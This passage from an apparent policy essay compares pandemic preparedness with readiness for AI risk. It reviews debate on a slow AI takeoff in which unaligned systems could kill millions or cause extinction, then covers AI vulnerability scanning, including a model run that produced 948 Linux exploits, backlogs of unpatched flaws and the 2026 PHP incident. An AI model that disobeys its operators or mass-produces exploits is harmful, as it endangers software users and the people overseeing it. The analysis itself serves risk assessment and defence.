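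The firms have also shown that they can fix a weakness quickly. Researchers at Microsoft found in 2023 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They told the software's makers privately, and the makers improved their products before the researchers published the result in 2025. On average, the improved software caught 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. This took no new law, because a few companies could make the repair and all of them wanted to, but it didn't address the firms that don't screen at all.

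Other countries have prepared on a larger scale. South Korea suffered an outbreak of MERS, a related coronavirus, in 2015 and afterwards changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first commercial covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. Finland began offering bird flu vaccine in 2024 to people whose work exposes them to the virus, before it had any human cases. In Britain, the inquiry had recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held one in autumn 2025. These governments all acted on a warning, and the Korean case suggests that it helps a lot if the warning was frightening, recent and nearby.

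### Does covid-19 predict how governments will respond to AI?

Early in the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that it offered possible lessons for a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. Her post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) uses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything people have lived through.

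Krakovna argues that before covid-19 governments had the advantages that optimists expect from a slow AI takeoff, and mostly wasted them. These advantages are time to learn from weaker systems, notice warnings and agree that there is a problem. Governments had dealt with SARS in 2003, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that spreads before people have symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment or tests. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects something similar with AI, where people who dismiss the danger can seem sensible until it is too late. She doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

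One commenter thought the comparison with AI unfair because the pandemic was full of new problems. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from one without the disease, but in 2020 every country wanted masks at once. The commenter expected fewer such surprises with AI, because weak and strong systems should disobey their operators for much the same reasons. Krakovna answered that anyone who expected a worldwide respiratory pandemic could have predicted a mask shortage. Another reader pointed to failures that involved nothing new, such as hospitals that did not start reusing equipment when they were plainly about to run out. The commenter conceded that these cases weakened the objection.

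The same commenter also argued that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if the dangers of AI took years to develop. Krakovna agreed that the 2020 response resembles a takeoff lasting months, but said that the better comparison for a slow takeoff is how well governments had prepared before 2020, when they had years of warnings and no emergency. The record since 2023 supports her point. Negotiations over the WHO annex and work on a replacement American rule on DNA both missed their deadlines when no emergency forced anyone to finish.

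The critic also objected that different people would be in charge of AI. The FDA would not regulate it, and many of the decisions would fall to technology companies full of specialists who understand the problem. People working on AI policy also seemed to the critic more capable than one would expect from the stories about the FDA. Another participant replied that any agency tends to use its powers to justify its existence, and that large companies have internal politics too. The British record suggests that expertise is not enough. The inquiry praised the government's scientific advisers for working very fast and well, but ministers still acted late.

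Some readers thought people would notice AI more easily than a virus, because they would see AI doing their jobs, whereas they needed careful statistics to see that covid-19 was worse than flu. Krakovna replied that someone with a helpful robot at home might conclude that the warnings were overblown, since the robot had never tried to take over the world. People can notice AI's present effects without believing a forecast about much stronger systems.

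A reader more pessimistic than Krakovna raised the objection most relevant to aligned AI. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, the first aligned systems would be only slightly ahead of unaligned ones, and keeping them aligned might make them slower or more expensive to run. Institutions would then have to hold back the unaligned systems until the aligned ones gained an edge. Gradual progress gives governments more time to act, but if this argument is right, it also makes government action more necessary.

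Krakovna said that the pandemic had surprised her only mildly and had changed her view of the risk from AI only a little. In a later comment she listed more failures, such as the travel bans that Britain and Canada imposed after the Omicron variant was already spreading at home. But she thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to ones they have already faced. The inquiry's finding about Delta supports that hope. Small disasters with weak AI might similarly teach governments something useful, provided that stronger systems fail in ways governments can recognise.

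*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post, draws a more cheerful lesson from the pandemic as a whole. It recommends expecting the median outcome, which is neither a highly competent response nor the end of the world. It predicts that governments will not ban AGI, and that AGI will not go away even if it kills millions of people, just as nobody eradicated the virus. It also expects politics to muddle the public argument and people to get by with partial solutions. The post concludes that people who worry about extinction are almost certainly too worried.

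A commenter objected that the median outcome might itself be extinction. If there is a 97 per cent chance that unaligned AI kills everyone or does something worse, then a middling response ends in disaster too. We can't tell from the pandemic whether this is so, because covid-19 killed roughly 1 per cent or fewer of the people it infected. Even countries that responded badly kept nearly all of their population and could try again with the next variant.

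## What happened when developers gave defenders a head start?

Software security offers a more direct test than pandemics, because one frontier developer gave defenders an AI before attackers had one like it. In April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could repair the flaws first. Nobody knows whether Mythos Preview is aligned, but it finds flaws well enough for us to see what people do once an AI has found them.

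### Who got the model, and for how long?

Glasswing started on 7 April with about 50 partners. They included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Google builds competing AI models, so Anthropic was willing to help at least one rival secure its products. Anthropic also promised about $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

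Anthropic then widened access in stages. By early June it was bringing in more partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). In August it let business customers have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot instruct the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

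In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme and created three levels of access. Operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest level, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The highest level is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each one.

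Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested these levels. Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt ten multi-stage hacking tasks five times each. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. At the middle level, for authorised attack tests, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic ran this test itself, and a determined criminal may get around the safeguards in ways that were not tested.

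How long the head start lasted depends on the attacker. OpenAI had a comparable model in the same month, but criminals who rely on open-weight models had to wait longer. Epoch's October estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking would put the best open model level with the closed models of March or April, so Glasswing's first partners had roughly half a year's head start on these criminals.

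### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic lends its models to partners and also uses them itself to scan open-source software. It adds each possible flaw the models find to a list of candidates. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some reports directly, without this check. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May figures come from the dashboard's first version.

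| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, possibly including false positives | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
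| Patched, as a share of all reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The outside firms judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid. They counted a flaw as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers could rarely reach that part of the code. The percentage therefore measures how often the model described a real flaw, rather than how often its report was useful.

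Much of the delay happens before any maintainer hears of a flaw. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates. Anthropic says many of the rest are real flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. More than 31,000 other candidates were still waiting for the firms to review them.

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled between May and November, though the two figures are only roughly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found before the November update that many of its reports were duplicates, and stopped counting the duplicates. Removing them raises the patched share. But with about 1,670 duplicates added back, the November share would be 629 out of 6,757, or 9.3 per cent, so some of the improvement is probably real.

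The number of unrepaired flaws has nevertheless grown much faster than the number of patches. In the 164 days between the two updates, maintainers released 532 patches, or about three a day, while the number of reports rose by about 21 a day. Reports without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace of patching, clearing them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of the directly sent reports will turn out to be wrong and need no patch, so the true backlog is smaller by an unknown amount.

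Maintainers have also become less responsive. They had acknowledged 91 per cent of the reports by May, but only 71 per cent by November. Part of the fall may be because maintainers who received reports in late October had little time to answer. Anthropic also now sends some direct reports without a request, whereas in May it sent them only to maintainers who had asked for them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allowed before it published a flaw, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the May reports, because their 90 days ended in August. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, most would still have lacked a patch in November, unless a great many were duplicates.

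### Why does VulnCheck count only 217 fixes?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Glasswing since it began. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes instead of 629. That is 0.57 per cent of all 37,966 candidates, a result he calls "a staggering failure".

The 217 comes from a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. For each flaw, Anthropic first publishes only a code computed from the details, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered them. It names the affected project only when the disclosure window closes, which until now has normally been about 45 days after a patch comes out. So a flaw fixed in mid-October can be counted in the dashboard's 629 but not yet in the ledger's 217.

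This delay is probably not the whole explanation. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard figure for early September as 421 patches and the ledger figure as 202. If the 45 days explained the whole gap, nearly all 421 patches should have been visible by 2 November. Garrity also found that Anthropic's lists of public advisories didn't match one another, so he has good reason to complain about its record-keeping.

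But 217 is almost certainly too low. Garrity himself has traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and catalogued flaws usually have a patch. He also says maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November, whereas the dashboard figure rose by 208.

Dividing by all the candidates also counts about 33,000 that maintainers had not heard of and so could not repair. The tiny percentage is a fair measure of how little of the model's output had yet made software safer, but it combines Anthropic's delay in reporting with the maintainers' delay in repairing. The 12.4 per cent figure is a better measure of the maintainers, though even that includes reports that arrived the week before.

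Both sides have a financial interest. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that this information matters more than finding thousands of new flaws. Anthropic sells the models, and it collects and defines its own statistics.

Garrity's best criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. This makes the backlog less frightening than its size suggests, but it also makes the reports less useful, because an overloaded maintainer needs to know which ones to read first.

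He also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, since defenders repair flaws privately so that attackers never use them. One flaw that Anthropic reported was in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers patched the flaw, so the lack of attacks shouldn't count against the project.

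### Why did Firefox and curl get such different results?

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can decide what goes into the next release, so it does not have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report.

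Other companies also repaired their own code quickly. Over three weeks in May, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by the end of the same period. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to firms fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

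The maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet, got less impressive results. They enrolled in an Anthropic scanning service in October and received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. VulnCheck's post of 9 November counted 19 rejections among the first 34 reports that curl published. Nine days later, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), gave the final results. Of the 45 reports, 5 described vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 described ordinary bugs, 3 described things that were not bugs, and 1 was completely wrong. The wrong one recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it described.

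These results are much lower than Anthropic's 94.2 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Of curl's 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real problem. Where the maintainers disagreed with the model's reports, it was mostly over whether a problem was a security risk. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so their 11 per cent would have been somewhat higher a year earlier.

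The curl team also kept up, and by 18 November it had assessed every report and dealt with all but 11 of the bugs. The project is unusually well organised and has experienced maintainers. The model found little of importance there partly because people had already searched the code for flaws for many years. A neglected project probably has more serious flaws and fewer people to repair them, so curl's results are weak evidence of what the model would find in one.

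Stenberg complains about the time the reports take. He says they are far too long, and that although some of the suggested patches were nearly right, someone usually had to work through the report and write the fix. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that invented AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The project now receives many mostly accurate ones, which he considers a much harder problem. A maintainer can learn to recognise and ignore nonsense, but has to deal with an accurate report even if the bug is unlikely ever to affect anyone.

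### How did Anthropic respond to the backlog?

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. A patch for a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average. Anthropic now agrees on a workable rate with a project before sending it a large batch. But the unreported flaws remain in the software, and someone else may find them while the maintainer works through the queue.

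In October Anthropic tried a different approach with OSS Scanner, the service that curl joined. It sends a project everything the model finds, without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by then but had managed to review only about 6,000. Skipping its own review lets Anthropic send reports immediately and leaves maintainers to check them.

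The reviewers may have added little when the flaws were serious. Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 ready to report, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and 1 invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). In the same article, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much of the web, says he found Anthropic's raw reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately.

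Unreviewed reports can also waste maintainers' time. Infobae reports that about 5,000 were sent before the scanner's launch, but the November dashboard lists only 3,225. Most of the difference is probably the duplicates that Anthropic later removed. If so, maintainers had received well over a thousand duplicates and had presumably read some of them before anyone noticed the repetition.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the scanner as a service for maintainers who already keep up with verified serious reports and want to do more. That restriction is sensible, since sending more reports to maintainers who can't answer the ones they have would achieve nothing. But neglected projects, where each repair would probably do the most good, still need another kind of help.

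In August Anthropic set up a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in credits for using its models. The fund is for patching widely used projects, automating repairs and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. TNW points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

The same $35 million would pay 175 engineers for a year at an invented salary of $200,000 each. If each fixed one flaw every two weeks, which is also an invented figure, they would fix about 4,550, slightly more than the whole backlog in November. New engineers would be slower than this at first, because they would not know the code and maintainers would have to check their work. Still, one large company or government department could afford to clear a backlog of this size.

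Meanwhile, maintainers are getting less time to fix flaws before they are made public. On 16 November Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the company is doing this because other people increasingly find the same flaws independently. Anthropic has not published some serious reports that are already past the old deadline, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team that looks for security flaws, will also move to 30 days, but not until January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

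A shorter deadline is hardest on maintainers who receive several reports at once. Suppose a maintainer receives five serious reports on the same day and needs two weeks for each. The patches are ready after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks. All five would meet a 90-day deadline, but only two would meet a 30-day one, and Anthropic would publish the other three flaws before they were patched. Keeping flaws secret for longer is not necessarily safer, though, because if criminals have already found them, secrecy only prevents users from protecting themselves.

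### What happened when OpenAI scanned Linux?

OpenAI has followed a similar policy. It vets security teams before giving them fuller access to its models, and in late 2025 it launched Aardvark, a tool that automates security work, according to TechInformed's *anthropic adds ai vulnerability scanning to claude code*. In its most informative experiment, in October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

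Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in a ten-day run, the model found 2,300 candidate bugs, and OpenAI's automated system reproduced 1,700. It also produced 948 working exploits that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a standard desktop Linux system. The run cost about $1.2 million in credits, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. The hacking competition Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one exploit of this kind.

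During the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 similar bugs in the kernel, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more. At ten patches a day, the 1,700 reproduced bugs would take nearly six months to repair, assuming no overlap with the others and no new reports. Linux has many paid contributors, so this pace is close to the best that open-source developers can do now. OpenAI says it is submitting patches along with its reports, starting with the most critical bugs. That should help more than reports alone, as long as its patches are better than most of those curl received.

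The low price also matters for attackers. A criminal group with access to a comparable model would need only one of the 948 exploits and could stop searching once it found one, while defenders have to fix the flaws behind all of them.

### Were there too few reviewers, or was finding flaws never the main problem?

On one reading of this record, the system worked well but had too few people to check reports. Anthropic had six outside firms for tens of thousands of candidate flaws, and even the confirmed flaws waited in a queue. More reviewers or a more accurate AI would shorten that queue. Only one of the 97 serious findings in the October test was invalid, so reviewing each one by hand may soon be unnecessary.

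But sending more reports didn't speed up patching. Patches continued at three or four a day while unpatched reports tripled, so reviewers were not the only shortage. Removing them from the process mostly moved the queue from Anthropic to the maintainers. Security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also regard repair as the real bottleneck.

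Still, finding flaws was sometimes the limit. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many once a better model found them, so it must have had spare capacity to repair flaws it hadn't known about. In October, Linux developers fixed a flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that had been in the kernel since version 4.4, about ten years earlier. The repair was only four lines long, and the flaw had lasted because nobody had noticed it. Even so, two weeks after the fix, some Linux distributors had still not passed the patch on to their users.

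The difference between Mozilla and a volunteer project suggests that staffing explains most of the rest, but figures from Glasswing's partners make this less certain. The partners are mostly large companies repairing their own systems, and they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws, a total that includes those found by Anthropic's own scanning. That is about 7 per cent, lower than the open-source figure of 12.4 per cent.

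The comparison is rough, because only 33 organisations supplied data, one patch can repair several flaws, and companies may sensibly leave minor flaws for later. But about a quarter of the flaws were of high or critical severity, and even if every patch had gone to those, more than two-thirds would have remained unfixed. So wealthy companies with their own engineers also found flaws much faster than they fixed them. They could pay for more repairs if they considered the danger urgent enough, so their delay is at least partly a matter of willingness.

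Better AI could make a large difference to volunteer projects without any change in what people want. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and each report takes ten hours: four to check the report, four to write a patch, and two to test and release it. Over 13 weeks, the maintainer can deal with six or seven reports. If an AI wrote reliable patches and cut the checking to one hour, each report would take three hours and the maintainer could deal with 21. That would be enough for 20 new reports in those 13 weeks, but not for the 60 that might arrive if the same progress made AI three times better at finding flaws.

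An aligned AI would be easier to trust with this work than a model that sometimes recommends introducing a vulnerability. It would also eventually run out of old flaws to find, at least in software that changes slowly, and could check new code before release. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run. The danger is greatest in the years before then, when AI has made old flaws easy to find and most remain unfixed.

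## Are software fixes installed in time?

Many organisations were slow to install patches even before AI began finding flaws in large numbers. In its yearly study of data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon tracks repairs of flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s list of flaws that attackers have already used. These are the flaws most worth fixing, though it can be sensible to leave a minor bug alone. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), about 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the KEV flaws in the latest year, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

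### What do the 43 days measure?

Organisations finished repairing only about a quarter of the flaws, so the 43-day median can't cover all of them. It presumably covers only the flaws they finished repairing, so the typical flaw took longer or stayed partly unrepaired.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, puts the median time from detection to repair much lower, at 9 days, the same as before (Abbasi 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The medians probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as repaired only when the organisation has fixed it everywhere. Suppose a hospital finds a flaw on 15 computers, patches the eighth on day 9 and the last on day 43. The median repair time per computer is 9 days, but attackers could still get in through an unpatched computer until day 43.

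This also explains how organisations can repair most of their machines but fix few flaws on every machine affected. Qualys expects about 9 per cent of cases to stay open indefinitely. If a flaw affects 14 machines, and each has an independent 9 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of fixing all 14 is 0.91¹⁴, or 27 per cent. The number 14 is made up to show that both companies' figures can be right.

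Organisations fixed more cases in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of cases grew faster. Total cases rose by 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million, while repairs within four weeks of CISA listing a flaw rose by 59 per cent, from about 216 million to 343 million. The share still open after four weeks therefore rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Abbasi concludes that extra staff could never close the gap and that firms need automated repair, which Qualys sells. His figures support only the weaker claim that work grew faster than capacity, and some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

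The sample probably makes small institutions look better at installing fixes than they are. Much of the data comes from customers of companies like Qualys, who pay somebody to look for flaws, and a city government with no security staff is unlikely to be among them. The figures are also a baseline from before the recent surge in AI-found flaws. Verizon says in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its 2025 data predates the latest models.

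### Can American agencies patch in three days?

On 10 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, CISA told federal civilian agencies to sort flaws by urgency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria in the order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04:

- The affected system is exposed to the public internet.
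- Attackers can fully automate the attack.
- The attack can give them control of the system.
- Attackers are already using the flaw.

Agencies have three days to repair a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Federal News Network reports that three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline. Both accounts can be correct if the fourth criterion only adds the check for intruders. Federal deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks.

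CISA hopes the directive will not create extra work, because agencies can postpone less urgent repairs. At one large agency it analysed, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and about 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Setting priorities this way is a sensible response to overload. But the percentages come from a single unnamed agency, and the urgent share will probably grow as AI makes more attacks easy to automate.

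Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA and now works for a security company, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, answers that CISA discussed the deadlines with some departments beforehand and chose three days over one because it believes they can manage three.

Nobody can judge yet who is right, because agencies have 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to meet the new timelines and there is no record of compliance. Agencies that miss a deadline may face only mild consequences, since SecurityWeek notes that CISA's earlier order did not penalise late agencies. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive does not directly bind federal contractors, although agencies must review their contracts. States, hospitals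 and private companies do not have to follow it.

CISA also lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025, so it has fewer people to help agencies that fall behind. An aligned AI could take over some of their work, such as sorting flaws by the four criteria, but it could not replace an official who persuades a reluctant department to switch off an important system for an evening.

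### Why did a known weakness in PHP last two years?

By common estimates, about 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. In October 2026 its developers released an emergency fix for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. This case is unusually informative because outsiders can follow it from the first suspicion to the installed patch.

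The suspicion dates from 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in several years. A researcher noticed signs of a weakness, but nobody could show how an attacker would exploit it. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but these risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the team decided by consensus, feared choosing wrongly, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that oversees PHP's development, has since called the delay "a structural failure", according to Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026).

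The developers cared about the problem but had few people to work on it. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Companies that earn billions from websites running PHP could easily have paid for more engineers, but like the water-plant operator, each would have paid mostly for other people's benefit.

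In May 2026 the PHP Foundation announced a new security team, with a grant from the open-source security project Alpha-Omega (The PHP Foundation, 2026). The team used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to check reports of flaws, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). In July the security company Calif began another audit, with access to restricted models through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August Calif reported that an attacker could use the weakness from 2024 to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying weakness that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it two weeks later.

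The team immediately made the repair its top priority. An AI-assisted demonstration had settled in a day whether the problem was urgent, a question people had been unable to settle for two years. This is some support for Christiano's hope that convincing demonstrations will change what people do, though these engineers already accepted that the weakness existed and had the authority to fix it. The demonstration could not help them decide which websites they should be willing to break. An AI might have helped with that too, by testing each possible repair against thousands of extensions.

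The release was ready on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and within the traditional 90-day limit for coordinated disclosure. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January 2027, the finder could have published the details on 10 September, 41 days before the patch was ready. But waiting was also dangerous. If two teams reported the same weakness on the same day, an attacker with a similar model could plausibly have found it that month.

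### How did the secret get out?

The people preparing the fix mostly kept it quiet for ten weeks. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the times of the leak and the early release, and Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports the earlier attempts Amazon recorded.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record attempted attacks |
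| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the release and move it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its demonstration |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes a version containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |

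A self-employed consultant with no connection to the project was among those who spread the numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologises and explains that a contact had passed on someone else's claim that there was no embargo. Leaks like this are hard to prevent once a fix involves many organisations. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent.

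Calif soon deleted its video, but copies were already circulating and helped others work out the attack. Chainguard had received the patch in advance, like other distributors, so that its users could update as soon as it was released. The PHP Foundation complained that Chainguard had published the fix more than six hours early, letting attackers study it while everybody else waited. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he had first talked to several researchers and had released the fix publicly, not just to customers.

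The early release probably did less harm because the video was already public. But Chainguard gained by protecting its own users first, while users of other suppliers bore most of the added risk. If every distributor did the same, developers would have to stop sharing patches in advance, and all users would get them later.

The leak on 20 October doesn't explain the attempts Amazon recorded three days earlier. Amazon says it doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws. Someone might have leaked them privately, or the attacker might have found them independently. Either way, at least one attacker had a head start over nearly everyone who ran PHP.

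### Who went offline?

Advance notice of a critical PHP security release gave administrators 18 and a half hours to prepare. In that time, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), they could list every machine running PHP, find out who was responsible for updating each one, and plan an interruption for the afternoon. The notice gave no technical details, so it helped defenders more than attackers.

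Security agencies also reacted quickly. On the day of the release, the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline if they couldn't update them immediately. The European Union's emergency team advised isolating such systems from public networks, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

Many operators took this seriously. Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites down that Wednesday, hundreds worldwide according to Greig. Several news reports also named Wikipedia, but according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), the affected service was Wikipedia's system for managing projects and tracking bugs.

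Going offline is a good emergency defence, since an operator can do it in minutes and needs no patch. It also shows that some governments will accept visible, immediate disruption to avoid a future harm. But the disruption was minor, because a ministry can manage for a day without its website. A hospital that disconnected its patient records would endanger people, so its managers would understandably hesitate.

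### Did attackers get in?

The reports on this appear to conflict, mostly because some count attempts and others count successes. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had recorded millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws by 22 October, but security firms had not yet confirmed that any had worked. The next day, researchers at Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but they withdrew the claim two days later because they could not confirm it.

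As of the afternoon of 26 October, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful intrusions, but on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. The intrusions showed that real attackers had a working method, but not that it worked on most servers. CISA added the flaws to its KEV catalogue the same day.

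Better evidence of real break-ins followed almost immediately. In an account also dated 26 October, the security company Dream reported that attackers had taken over 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three appeared to belong to networks linked to the US government. Another security supplier, Check Point, has since reported attacks on its own products going back to 30 October, some using destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

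The evidence suggests that attackers broke into at least a few dozen systems, some of them important, but did not carry out the mass break-in that many experts had feared. Intruders often stay hidden for months, so the number of systems known to be affected will probably rise.

Prompt patching only partly explains why the damage stayed small. Attackers have to adapt this attack to each server's setup, and the security company Kaspersky said in early November that a version that works everywhere would be hard to write. Its investigation identified about 19,000 devices, of which attackers had selected only 240 as targets. Many owners who had done nothing were therefore safe for the time being. They may not be as lucky with the next flaw, because AI is also making it easier to adapt an attack to each target.

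### How many servers have the fix?

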